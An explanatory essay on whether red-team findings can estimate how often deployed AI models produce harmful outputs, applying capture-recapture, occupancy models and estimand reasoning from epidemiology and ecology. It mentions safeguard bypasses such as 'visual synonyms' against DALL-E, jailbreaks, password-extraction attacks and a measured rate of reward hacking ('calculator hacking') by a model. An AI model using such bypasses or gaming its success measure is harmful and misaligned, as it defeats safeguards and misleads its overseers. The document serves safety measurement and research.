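# Estimating how often a model produces harmful outputs from red-team findings when some failures are easier to find than others

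## What red-team findings count and what prevalence means

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI model produce harmful output, so that its developer can fix the weakness before it causes harm. The testers may be the developer's own staff, outside experts, crowdworkers or other AI models. The name comes from the military and computer security, where a red team plays the adversary. OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and it describes some of their results in the documents it publishes with new models.

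Readers of red-team results want to know how often the model produces harmful outputs for ordinary users, but the testers were working on a different question. Epidemiologists face a similar problem. The number of diagnosed cases of a disease depends on how many people have it and how hard doctors look for it, and both vary by place and year. Epidemiologists have built models that estimate the two separately. Whether such models could use red-team findings to estimate how common harmful output is depends first on what counts as a finding.

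### What a campaign records

A campaign is one round of red-teaming, with its own people, tools, instructions and model version. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs one. The company picks testers to suit the risks it cares about, decides which version of the model they will see, gives them an interface and instructions, and then sorts through what they submit. Testers typically record the prompt and the response (or the whole conversation), the category of harm, a risk level, and how they chose that level. A harmful output class, or category for short, is a defined kind of harmful response, such as usable instructions for a crime.

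None of those fields records how many attempts failed or indicates how often a user would type something similar. Red teams have little reason to collect either. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) notes that even after a prompt has worked once, Microsoft's red team might still not know how likely that prompt, or one like it, is to elicit harm again, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

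The natural thing to count is the failure mode, a distinct way of getting a harmful output. Red-teamers testing DALL-E found that "visual synonyms", descriptions of something that looks like the forbidden subject without naming it, got past the defences against sexually explicit images. Thousands of prompts could exploit that trick, but it would still count as one failure mode. A finding is a failure mode that a campaign triggered, recognised and recorded. The boundaries between failure modes are partly a matter of convention. A team that files every visual synonym separately will report more failure modes for the same model than a team that files them together, so counts are comparable only if teams draw the boundaries by the same rule.

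People mistake counts of red-team findings for measurements of the model. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a challenge in which 54 experts, and later more than 300 online participants, looked for cultural bias in four language models. Campaign Asia reported that biases were surfacing "alarmingly easily in everyday use", since 86.1% of the bias incidents came from a single prompt. That figure is a share of findings, so it is compatible with almost any rate of bias in everyday conversations. The scoring may also have raised it, because testers earned points for eliciting the most harmful responses with the fewest prompts, according to IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The exercise was closer to everyday use than most, because the organisers had told testers to write as benign users. Even so, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive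 Summary* describes the observations only as "indicative signals", given the limits of the experiment.

A higher count can be a good sign. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a paper from an industry body, warns that a company may report more harmful outputs because it has widened its testing or got better at spotting them. It also notes that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts mean something very different from 500 in 10 million. Dividing the count by the number of attempts helps, but the result is a success rate under attack, and users are mostly not trying to attack the model.

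### Failure modes, success rates and prevalence

The number of failure modes measures how many different ways a system goes wrong. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems in a two-day exercise under a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That count doesn't measure how often each failure occurs, so some of the 139 might turn up in daily use and others might never occur outside the exercise.

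The attack success rate is the share of attack goals, such as getting instructions for building a phishing website, that a grader judges the attacker to have met. The grader is the person or model that decides whether an output is harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that the unit is the goal and not the single attempt, since a study that tries each goal many times and counts it as met after one success will report a higher rate than a study that tries once. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) instead divides successes by attempts. It covers a later contest in which more than 80 testers had three hours to extract hidden passwords from simulated apps. Attacks that exploited the way a model processes individual characters succeeded 21.59% of the time in English and 52.54% in regional languages. These rates describe deliberate attacks,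 so they don't measure how often ordinary conversations in those languages leak a password.

Success rates can also change when only the test changes. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, ran 22,500 simulated attacks with the same attacking model and method but different instructions. Against one target, GLM-5.2, the attacker succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and 5.1% when they named only loss of life. Because the researchers set the wording themselves, the difference is hard to attribute to anything else. They used one AI attacker and one AI grader, however, so human teams might show a larger or smaller gap.

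Prevalence is the share of a deployed model's responses in ordinary use that fall in a harmful output class. Ordinary use includes attackers, but only as often as they actually turn up. The shares are usually small, so they are easier to read per 100,000 responses. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report such rates for OpenAI's models. In a filtered slice of ChatGPT traffic, they measured 35.2 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking" by GPT-5.4, a kind of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). They also warn that results from conventional tests may not track what happens in deployment, because developers pick the prompts for being difficult, severe or adversarial.

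### From failure modes to findings

Detection probability is the chance that a campaign records a failure mode that exists. Testers must first trigger the failure, and then somebody must recognise the response as harmful. If testers trigger half the failure modes in a category and 40% of those are recognised, the detection probability for that category is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Which failures get triggered depends on where people search. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that some testers in the exercises it reviewed had little time and kept returning to the same risk area because harmful output came easily there. Areas that take more work may have gone untested. A few testers can also produce most of the attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) collected 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from about 15% of the testers, so the habits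 of a small group largely determined what the campaign could find.

After eliciting an output, a red team must still decide whether it counts as harmful. A practitioner quoted in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) says that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem" (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). Some of the practitioners were unsure whether to call a response harmful as soon as the model engages with a harmful request, or only when the information is accurate and usable. Two teams could therefore record different numbers of findings from the same transcripts. Automated graders do not remove this difficulty, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that inconsistent evaluation of harmfulness undermines comparisons between red-teaming results.

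Put together, these pieces give a simple relation:

$$E[F_{c,t}] = N_{c,t} \times p_{c,t}$$

Here $F_{c,t}$ is the number of findings in category $c$ from campaign $t$, and $E$ denotes expected value. $N_{c,t}$ is the number of failure modes in that category in the model version under test, and $p_{c,t}$ is their detection probability in that campaign. If some failure modes are easier to find than others, $p_{c,t}$ is the average across all of them. The relation assumes that no harmless response is recorded as a finding.

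A campaign reports only the left-hand side. Eighty findings are equally consistent with 100 failure modes at a detection probability of 0.8, 400 at 0.2, or 8,000 at 0.01. $N$ and $p$ are not separately identifiable from a single count, which can be used to estimate only their product. Knowing $p$ would make it possible to estimate $N$, but campaigns rarely offer a way to learn $p$. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats red-teaming as measurement, similarly notes that nobody can know what fraction of the possible attacks testers tried unless somebody specified in advance what they should cover.

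Epidemiologists write the same relation the other way round. In *How to assess case-finding in chronic diseases*, Brinks (2016) defines the detected share as diagnosed cases divided by all cases. Multiplying the diagnosed cases by its reciprocal gives the total. The reciprocal is much like the "dark figure" of unreported crime in criminology. In the diabetes study he uses as an example, 7.2% of men aged 60 to 64 had a diagnosis and another 8.1% had the disease without one, a detected share of 47%. Among men aged 65 to 69, the figures were 13.3% and 8.9%, a detected share of 60%. Diagnosed diabetes was 85% more common in the older group, but diabetes itself was only 45% more common, because a larger share of the older men's cases had been detected.

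The same effect could mislead a reader of red-team findings. Suppose a model has 100 failure modes in category A and 400 in category B, and two teams together find 80 in A and 76 in B. B has four times as many failure modes as A, but the raw counts make the categories look about equally bad. The teams missed 324 failure modes in B and 20 in A. Their joint detection probability was 0.19 in B and 0.80 in A, which a reader couldn't work out from the two totals alone.

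### From failure modes to prevalence

For diabetes, correcting the case count for undetected cases is enough to estimate prevalence, because the count is of people with the disease and prevalence is the share of people who have it. The same correction is not enough for red-team findings, because red-teamers count failure modes, whereas prevalence is a share of responses. A failure mode that one user encounters in a year adds one to the count, and so does one that thousands of users encounter every day.

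Getting from one unit to the other takes a further quantity, the share of ordinary responses in which each failure mode occurs. Call it $q_i$ for failure mode $i$. If no response involves two failure modes at once, the prevalence of a category is the sum of these shares, or equivalently the number of failure modes times their average frequency:

$$\text{prevalence}_c = \sum_i q_i = N_c \times \bar{q}_c$$

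(With overlap, the sum counts some responses twice and comes out too high.)

Suppose in the invented example each failure mode in A accounts for one response in a million, each in B accounts for one in 100 million, and none overlap. Prevalence in A is then 100 in a million, or 10 per 100,000 responses. In B it is 400 in 100 million, or 0.4 per 100,000.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
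| Findings by the two teams together | 80 | 76 |
| Failure modes that exist | 100 | 400 |
| Joint detection probability | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Frequency of each failure mode in ordinary use | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Prevalence per 100,000 responses | 10 | 0.4 |

Categories A and B have the same raw count, but B has four times as many failure modes, and A's prevalence is 25 times higher. A developer who relied on perfectly corrected counts would therefore start with B, which is the wrong choice if the goal is to reduce the number of harmful responses reaching users.

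The two formulas share only $N$. Detection probability depends on the testers and their methods, while $q$ depends on what users type and how the model responds. The two quantities may well be related, since a failure that users run into often is probably easier for testers to find too, and in the example the teams mostly found the more frequent failures. But the strength of that relation has to be measured. Testers look for failures on purpose, and an expert may need only ten minutes to find a trick that no ordinary user ever tries.

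Both figures in the bottom row are large enough to matter. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that handle billions a day. At one billion responses a day, the model in the example would produce 100,000 harmful responses in category A and 4,000 in category B. If A were insults and B were weapons instructions, B could still deserve attention first, because prevalence doesn't measure how severe a harm is.

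### Four positions

Can statistical models that separate the true number of cases from the chance of detecting them turn red-team findings into prevalence estimates for a deployed model? They would have to work across categories and over time, using recorded covariates such as tester skill or hours spent.

Some would estimate prevalence by modelling how testers detect failures. They would compare the failure modes that different campaigns found, use the overlap to estimate how many every campaign missed (a method called capture-recapture), and work from there to prevalence. Sceptics reject this inference because testers choose their attacks in order to succeed, so the findings can show that a failure exists but not how often users meet it. A third group would add an anchor sample, which is a random sample of real conversations drawn without regard to what the testers found, and use it to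 relate the findings to actual frequencies. A fourth option is to estimate prevalence from ordinary conversations instead and leave red-teamers to look for failures nobody has thought of yet.

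## The case for estimating what red-teamers missed

From a single count of findings, we cannot separate the number of failure modes from the chance of detecting them, but we might be able to with two searches of the same model. If a second team works without seeing the first team's results and finds mostly the same failure modes, there are probably few left to find. If the two teams' lists barely overlap, each team has probably found only a small part of the model's failure modes.

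Capture-recapture methods can estimate how many failures red-teamers missed. Ecologists use them to count wild animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and check how many animals in a later catch are marked. Epidemiologists use the same methods to count patients from incomplete registers, treating each register as a catch.

### Estimating from the overlap of two lists

Suppose team 1 finds $n_1$ failure modes, team 2 finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them are on both lists. The total number, $N$, is unknown. Team 2's list works as a test of team 1. Of the $n_2$ failure modes on it, team 1 also found $m$, so team 1's detection probability is about $m/n_2$. But that probability is also team 1's share of the whole population, $n_1/N$. Setting the two equal gives

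$$\frac{n_1}{N} \approx \frac{m}{n_2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applies the method to gaps in the activity logs of AI agents and estimates the number of missing items directly. To estimate how many items neither search found, multiply the number only the first found by the number only the second found, then divide by the number both found. Adding the number of items that at least one search found to this estimate gives the same $\hat{N}$.

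The estimate rests on four assumptions. The population of failure modes must be the same for both teams, which in practice means they test the same model version behind the same safeguards. The lists must be independent, meaning that a failure mode on team 1's list is no more or less likely than any other to be on team 2's. Teams that use the same library of attacks will overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low, and teams that agree beforehand to search different areas will overlap too little, which makes it too high. Each team must be as likely to find one failure mode as any other (equal catchability). Finally, the matching between lists must be exact, so someone has to decide whether two teams' visual synonyms are one failure mode or two.

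The estimate is also wrong if teams record harmless outputs as findings. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about a computer-checked piece of mathematics, calculates the error in a simple case. If one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true total divided by the other list's precision, which is the share of its entries that are genuine. If only 80% of that list's entries were genuine, the estimate would be 25% too high.

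The two teams in the invented example meet all four assumptions within each category. In category A, team 1 finds 60 failure modes and team 2 finds 50, with 30 in common. In category B, each team finds 40, with 4 in common.

| | Category A | Category B | Both categories pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1's findings | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Team 2's findings | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Found by both teams | 30 | 4 | 34 |
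| Found by at least one team | 80 | 76 | 156 |
| Estimate, $n_1 n_2 / m$ | 100 | 400 | 265 |
| Failure modes that exist | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The overlaps are enough to recover the right answer in each category. Theodoro's version gives the number of missed failure modes directly, as 30 × 20 / 30 = 20 in A and 36 × 36 / 4 = 324 in B.

The example is tidy because the overlaps come out exactly at their expected values. Real overlaps vary by chance, and this matters far more in B. If the teams had happened to share 2 failure modes in B, the estimate would be 800, and if they had shared 6 it would be 267. Moving the overlap in A by the same amount, to 28 or 32, changes that estimate only to 107 or 94. A common adjustment for small counts, Chapman's formula, adds one to each number before dividing and then subtracts one from the result:

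$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

Chapman's formula gives 99 in A and 335 in B. It still gives an estimate when the lists share no findings, but an estimate based on only four shared findings is imprecise. The correction is therefore least precise in the categories with the lowest detection probability, where it matters most. More searching improves precision because it produces more overlap.

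### Why the categories have to stay separate

An analyst who ignores the categories gets a pooled estimate of about 265, little more than half the true total of 500 (last column of the table).

Across both categories team 1 found 20% of the failure modes and team 2 found 18%. Independent searches with those success rates would share about 0.20 × 0.18 × 500 = 18 findings. The teams shared 34, because both did well in A and badly in B. The formula treats the extra overlap as a sign that little is left to find. In general, if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two teams' chances of finding a given failure mode, and bars denote averages over all failure modes,

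$$\frac{\hat{N}_{\text{pooled}}}{N} \approx \frac{\bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2}{\overline{p_1 p_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{cov}(p_1,p_2)/(\bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2)}$$

where cov is the covariance, which is positive when both teams find the same things easy. In the example the ratio is 0.036 / 0.068 = 0.53. If the covariance is zero, there is no bias, even when one team's detection is very uneven. A team that searched every category equally well would therefore protect the estimate from the other team's habits.

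C. Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming described the usual remedy, stratification, in 1949. They were comparing official registers of births and deaths in India with lists from a house-to-house survey, and some kinds of events were more likely than others to be missing from both. They proposed dividing the population into groups whose members had similar chances of appearing on a list, estimating the size of each group separately, and adding the estimates. Here the group estimates add up to 100 + 400 = 500.

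The main reason for optimism about estimating what red-teamers missed is that analysts can adjust for the most obvious source of uneven detection. Some categories of failure are easier to search than others, but campaigns already record the category of each finding.

### Letting detection depend on covariates

Stratification quickly leaves too little data in each group. Separating ten categories, five languages and three styles of attack would make 150 groups, and the two teams in the example have only 156 findings between them. Most groups would have no overlap between the teams, so the two-list formula would require dividing by zero.

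Huggins in 1989 and Alho in 1990 published a way round this. Instead of giving each group its own detection probability, the analyst fits a logistic regression in which detection depends on recorded covariates. For failure mode $i$ and team $j$,

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j + \beta^{\top} x_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that team $j$ finds failure mode $i$, and $\alpha_j$ reflects the team's overall skill. The covariates $x_{ij}$ describe the failure mode (such as its category or the number of conversation turns needed to trigger it) and the team's effort (such as the hours it spent on that category).

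An ordinary logistic regression would need the failure modes that nobody found, and those are exactly what is missing. Huggins and Alho instead fit the model only to failure modes that at least one team found, and ask which team found each of them. With two independent teams, the chance that at least one finds failure mode $i$ is

$$\pi_i = 1 - (1-p_{i1})(1-p_{i2})$$

Given that somebody found it, the chance that both did is $p_{i1}p_{i2}/\pi_i$, and the chances for team 1 alone and team 2 alone follow in the same way. The analyst chooses the coefficients that make the observed pattern of shared and unshared findings most likely. The last step is to let each finding stand for itself and for others like it that everyone missed:

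$$\hat{N} = \sum_{i \,\text{found}} \frac{1}{\hat{\pi}_i}$$

A failure mode with an 80% chance of being found counts as 1.25 failure modes, and one with a 10% chance counts as ten.

In the running example, suppose category is the only covariate and its effect can differ between teams. The estimated chances of detection in category A are 30/50 = 0.6 for team 1 and 30/60 = 0.5 for team 2, so $\pi$ is 0.8 and the 80 findings give an estimated total of 100. In category B both teams' chances are 4/40 = 0.1, so $\pi$ is 0.19 and the 76 findings give an estimated total of 400. These totals match the stratified estimates. Regression is more useful when there are too many covariates to divide the data into separate groups, because findings in English can then help to estimate the effect of conversation length, for example, on findings in Malay. However, the analyst must either assume the effect is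 similar in both languages or find enough data to estimate the difference.

The adjustment accounts only for differences in detectability that the covariates capture. Two failure modes with the same category, language and length get the same estimated chance of detection, even if finding one of them takes an idea that few testers would have.

### Searching the same place more than once

Unlike capture-recapture, which starts from a list of things found, occupancy models start from a list of places to look, so they can also use data from searches that found nothing. Ecologists use them to estimate what share of sites a species lives in when surveyors may visit a site and miss the species.

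*Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) sets out the standard version. Let $z_i$ be 1 if site $i$ contains the species and 0 if it doesn't, and let $f_{ij}$ be 1 if visit $j$ to that site detects it. Then

$$z_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\psi_i), \qquad f_{ij} \mid z_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(z_i\, p_{ij})$$

$$\log\frac{\psi_i}{1-\psi_i} = \beta_0 + X_i^{\top}\beta, \qquad \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_0 + W_{ij}^{\top}\alpha$$

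In the first line, the species is present with probability $\psi_i$, and a visit can detect it only if it is present. The second line models presence and detection with separate regressions. The covariates for presence, $X_i$, describe the site (its temperature or elevation, for example). The covariates for detection, $W_{ij}$, can also include conditions that change between visits, such as the time of day.

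Repeating the test makes it possible to tell the two apart. Suppose 100 blood samples are each tested twice, and 32 are positive both times, 16 once and 52 never. If there are no false positives, all 48 samples with a positive result are infected, and the disagreements show how often the test misses an infection. Each round produced 40 positives on average, and 32 of those were also positive in the other round, so one test detects an infection 32/40 = 80% of the time. About 40/0.8 = 50 samples are therefore infected, 2 more than the tests found. This is the same calculation as the two-list estimate, 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, but here the analyst also knows the total number of samples and so can estimate the prevalence, 50%, as well as the count.

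Van Hemert, Meixell and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence and diversity of avian blood parasites in a resident northern passerine*, used the method on 186 crows from six sites in Alaska. They tested every blood sample twice for three kinds of parasite. A single test detected *Leucocytozoon*, the most common, in 91% of infected males but only 76% of infected females. In the best model, prevalence varied by site and year, from 21% at one site in 2008 to 100% at another in 2007, and the researchers found no support for a difference between the sexes. Without repeat tests, the lower detection rate in females could have been mistaken for a lower infection rate. The corrections were small, because two tests that each detect 76% of infections together miss only about 6%.

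One covariate can also affect both presence and detection. In *Stocking African catfish in Lake Victoria provides effective biocontrol of snail vectors*, Proud, Allan and colleagues (2025) examined stool samples from schoolchildren in Tanzania for the parasite that causes schistosomiasis, treating the slides as repeated tests. In their best-fitting model, area predicted both how many children were infected and how easily a slide revealed the infection. Red-teaming would need a similar model because the category of harm probably affects both how many failure modes exist and how easily testers find them. A model that included only one of these effects would attribute the other to it.

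To use an occupancy model, a developer would first have to define the "sites". These could be attack scenarios, such as a request for phishing instructions, disguised as fiction, in Malay. Several testers would try each scenario separately and record every attempt. The occupancy model would then estimate the share of scenarios in which a failure exists, including some in which no tester triggered one. A list of scenarios fixed in advance would also give testers a specification of what to cover, which is usually missing, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter. The estimate would not cover attacks outside the list.

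### Two corrections in practice

Sleeping sickness is a parasitic disease that is fatal unless treated, and health workers look for it by screening whole villages. *Prevalence and under-detection of gambiense human African trypanosomiasis during mass screening sessions* (Checchi, Cox and colleagues, 2012) analysed 604 sessions, targeting about 710,000 people, from three projects that Médecins Sans Frontières ran in Uganda and Southern Sudan. Screening missed cases because some villagers stayed away and the tests failed to detect some of the infected people who came. But infected people were about twice as likely as others to attend, so prevalence was higher among the people screened than in the village as a whole.

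To measure the difference in attendance between infected and uninfected villagers, the researchers looked at how observed prevalence changed with turnout. In sessions that found any cases, prevalence was higher when fewer villagers came, as would be expected if infected people were more eager to attend. The researchers then took estimates of the tests' accuracy from earlier work and simulated each session 10,000 times for each possible number of true cases, to see which numbers most often reproduced the health workers' recorded results.

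In the Kiri project in Southern Sudan, health workers diagnosed 221 people, or 0.45% of those screened. The researchers estimated true prevalence in two ways. Adding up the single best-fitting number of cases from each session gave 0.46%, which would mean the screening had found 84% of cases. Drawing repeatedly from all the plausible numbers and taking the median total gave 0.90%, which would mean it had found only 42%. The researchers suggest that the truth lies in between. They also consider Kiri's results less robust than the others, because about half of its sessions drew more people than lived in the village.

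The correction doesn't always raise the figure. In Adjumani, Uganda, observed prevalence was about 0.9% and the estimates were 0.59% and 0.87%. In the third project, Arua-Yumbe, observed prevalence was 0.21% and the estimates were 0.18% and 0.24%. Although roughly 20% to 50% of cases had gone undetected, opposing errors had largely cancelled out, and Checchi and colleagues concluded that observed prevalence was a reasonable approximation for monitoring.

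This is useful support for modelling detection, even though the model revealed no large hidden epidemic, because nobody could otherwise have known that the errors roughly cancelled. A red-team success rate has opposing errors too. Testers choose prompts they expect to work, as infected villagers chose to attend, and this pushes the rate above what ordinary users would see. Graders also fail to recognise some harmful responses, which pushes the rate down. There is no particular reason to expect these errors to cancel, and their balance could easily differ between categories.

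Santostasi, Ciucci and colleagues (2019), in *Use of hidden Markov capture–recapture models to estimate abundance*, tested a correction for estimating what share of a wolf population is part dog. They used simulated populations, so they knew the true share. Each population began with 100 animals, about 70 pure wolves and 30 hybrids, and simulated surveyors looked for them on five or ten occasions. The researchers compared a model's estimates with "naive prevalence", the share of hybrids among the animals that surveyors saw and classified.

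When hybrids were harder to detect than pure wolves, naive prevalence was too low. Making both kinds of animal easier to find didn't cure the problem, and the naive figure's bias actually grew. The model instead used each animal's record of sightings to estimate detection probabilities for wolves and hybrids separately, then divided the number seen of each by its own probability:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{n_h/\hat{p}_h}{n_h/\hat{p}_h + n_w/\hat{p}_w}$$

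where $n$ is the number seen, $\hat{p}$ the estimated detection probability, and the subscripts stand for hybrids and wolves. This is the weighting that Huggins and Alho use, with one weight per kind of animal. With five occasions and high detectability, the naive figure's root mean squared error (a measure of typical error) ranged from 0.26 to 0.48, while the model's never exceeded 0.04. When detectability was low the model did worse on the first occasion, with an error of 0.30 against 0.07, and about as badly on the second. It was clearly better on the last three. When wolves and hybrids were equally easy to detect and classify, the two methods performed similarly.

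The correction can make estimates worse when data are sparse. The simulations also showed that raising detectability within each occasion improved the estimates more than adding occasions did. If the same holds for red-teaming, a developer with a fixed budget would do better to fund two or three thorough campaigns than ten shallow ones.

The researchers then applied the model to 39 real animals, which they identified from droppings in an Italian national park. Across five two-month periods, naive prevalence was between 20% and 46%, and the model's estimates were between 23% and 53%. The model estimated that hybrids were slightly easier to detect than wolves, which alone would have made its prevalence estimates lower than the naive ones. They were higher because the model also assigned a class to eight animals that genetic tests could not classify, which naive prevalence left out. Red-teamers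 have the same problem with responses that graders cannot agree on. Dropping those responses could bias a prevalence estimate even if testers triggered every kind of failure equally well. The evidence from the park is weak because there were so few animals. The first period's confidence interval ran from 7% to 55%, and the naive figure lay inside the interval in every period.

Santostasi and colleagues, writing about wolves, argue that anyone who uses naive prevalence should have to show that detection and classification are equally likely for every group. Their argument applies well beyond wolves, because comparing raw counts already relies on a model of detection in which every category has the same detection probability. That assumption is hard to defend for red-teaming, and with a fitted model readers can at least see what has replaced it.

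### What red-teamers would have to record

Most of the ingredients have a counterpart in red-teaming, though campaigns often don't keep the necessary records.

| In epidemiology or ecology | In red-teaming | Record the analyst would need |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or animal | Failure mode | A shared rule for deciding when two findings are the same |
| Register or capture occasion | Team or campaign | Every team that found each failure mode, including repeats |
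| Site or sample that surveyors test repeatedly | Attack scenario fixed in advance | Every attempt, including those that failed |
| Covariates for detection, such as a bird's sex | Hours, tester skill, tools, language | Effort on each category, not only the campaign's total |
| Sensitivity of a diagnostic test | Chance that a grader recognises a harmful response | The grader's results on responses that experts have already judged |

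Repeats are the easiest of these to lose. A developer that wants to fix weaknesses has no use for a second report of the same one, and might delete it or tell the next team not to look there. But capture-recapture needs those repeats to estimate what both teams missed. Two teams' merged list of 156 distinct findings can give an estimate of 500 weaknesses in total, but only if it records who found what.

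The list of covariates would have to be fairly long. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who is attacking and how) and the way the evaluators sample. A red team chooses everything on this list and could record it, and these regressions can use recorded differences. That is a reason to doubt the sceptical reading that such rates mean little outside their own test.

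Grader errors may be the easiest part to measure. A developer can give graders responses that experts have already judged and measure how many harmful ones they miss. Even a few answers known for certain can help. Santostasi and colleagues cite a study in which the sex of about 80% of the animals was uncertain, and genetically confirming the sex of 24 of the 4,025 individuals greatly improved model fitting.

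### Turning corrected findings into prevalence

Everything so far estimates a number of failure modes, or a share of attack scenarios. To reach prevalence, the analyst also needs $q_i$, the share of ordinary responses in which failure mode $i$ occurs. The weighting that Huggins and Alho use extends to this easily. Instead of counting each finding as $1/\pi_i$ failure modes, count its frequency as $q_i/\pi_i$:

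$$\widehat{\text{prevalence}}_c = \sum_{i \,\text{found in}\, c} \frac{q_i}{\pi_i}$$

This works because a failure mode enters the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and contributes $q_i/\pi_i$ when it does, so on average it contributes $q_i$. Adding these averages over all failure modes gives the prevalence, provided each mode had some chance of being found and no response involves more than one.

In category A of the example, each failure mode accounts for one response in a million, so the 80 findings give an estimate of 80 × (1 in a million) / 0.8, or 10 harmful outputs per 100,000 responses. In category B, the 76 findings give 76 × (1 in 100 million) / 0.19, or 0.4 per 100,000. Both estimates match the true values. Without the correction for detection, they would be 8 and 0.076 per 100,000. The correction therefore raises the estimate for A by a quarter and multiplies the estimate for B by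 more than five.

Red-teaming cannot supply $q_i$, which requires data on use. On the earlier assumption of a billion responses a day, each failure mode in A would occur about 1,000 times a day and each one in B about ten times. Ten responses in a billion are too few to find by reading, so a developer would have to search its logs automatically for the patterns the red team described. Outside researchers, who rarely have access to such logs, could estimate the number of failure modes but not the prevalence.

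Still, the formula requires frequencies only for the failure modes that somebody found, and searching for a known pattern is much easier than searching for every possible harm. The developer could use the findings to decide what to look for in the logs, and the overlap between teams to estimate how much to add for the failure modes nobody found.

The sum can be very unstable when a common failure is hard for testers to find. Suppose a failure mode occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, but testers have only a 1% chance of finding it. It would add nothing to the estimate in 99 campaigns out of 100, and 1,000 per 100,000 in the other. The average is correct, but every individual estimate is far off. If common failures are usually easy to find, the failure modes that everyone missed will mostly be rare ones that contribute little. Prevalence could then be easier to estimate than the number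 of failure modes. A developer could start to check whether common failures are easier to find by comparing frequency and ease of detection for the failure modes it already knows about.

The connection is exact in one kind of test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the "missing mass", the total probability of the failures that testing has not revealed. The method requires test cases drawn independently from a single distribution. If that distribution is ordinary use, a failure's frequency determines its chance of appearing in the test, and $q_i$ and $\pi_i$ no longer need separate estimates. Red-teamers choose each attack based on what has just worked, so their findings don't come from independent draws.

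### Has anyone tried it?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a capture-recapture or occupancy model to red-team findings of harmful outputs, so the case for using these models rests on the mathematics and on results from other fields.

The closest established use of capture-recapture is in software engineering. Since the early 1990s, researchers have treated each inspector's list of defects as a capture to estimate how many defects remain after inspection. Like red-teamers, inspectors deliberately look for hidden faults and find some more easily than others.

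Researchers have already applied related estimators to language models, but to count things other than failures. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) applies methods for estimating the number of species in a habitat to the brands and websites that appear when a model is asked the same questions repeatedly. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much of a model's knowledge has not yet appeared in its outputs. Its estimator relies most directly on items that have appeared only once or twice, since many such items suggest that many others have not appeared at all.

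Security work is closer to red-teaming. Theodoro cites a 2026 preprint that uses capture-recapture to estimate how complete an AI-run security audit of a web application is, treating each of several audit approaches as a capture. Theodoro's own study estimates how many AI agent actions are missing from every log. In the main condition, its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs kept for analysis, out of 300 planned. But log records carry identifiers that make them easy to match, and unlike a red-teamer, logging software doesn't choose what to record by guessing where the interesting actions are.

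## The case that red-team findings cannot yield prevalence

Red-team findings don't show how often each failure mode occurs in ordinary use. Sceptics think that modelling the testers more carefully can't fix this, because it won't reveal what users do.

Sceptics can draw on a measurement argument from Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, who address the narrower question of when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. They don't extend the argument to prevalence, and doing so would need separate support.

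### What an attack success rate estimates

Suppose a medical trial finds that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about these figures because they estimate survival in a wider population, the quantity statisticians call the estimand. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, a bigger sample wouldn't have fixed the comparison, because the two figures would have had different estimands.

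Chouldechova and colleagues use this analogy to argue that an attack success rate is also an estimate, and that researchers often don't specify what it estimates. To specify it, they would have to state the success criteria (which responses count as undesirable), the distribution of goals (which harmful requests attackers make, and how often) and the conditions of the attack, such as whether attackers can practise on the target itself. They would also need a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure. In the simplest case, with one response per goal, the estimand is

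$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim D}\left[\,s(L(P);P) = 1\,\right]$$

where $P$ is a harmful request drawn from the goal distribution $D$, $L(P)$ is the system's response, and $s$ equals 1 if the response meets the success criteria. A different choice of $D$, $s$, conditions or combining rule gives a different $\alpha$, even for the same system.

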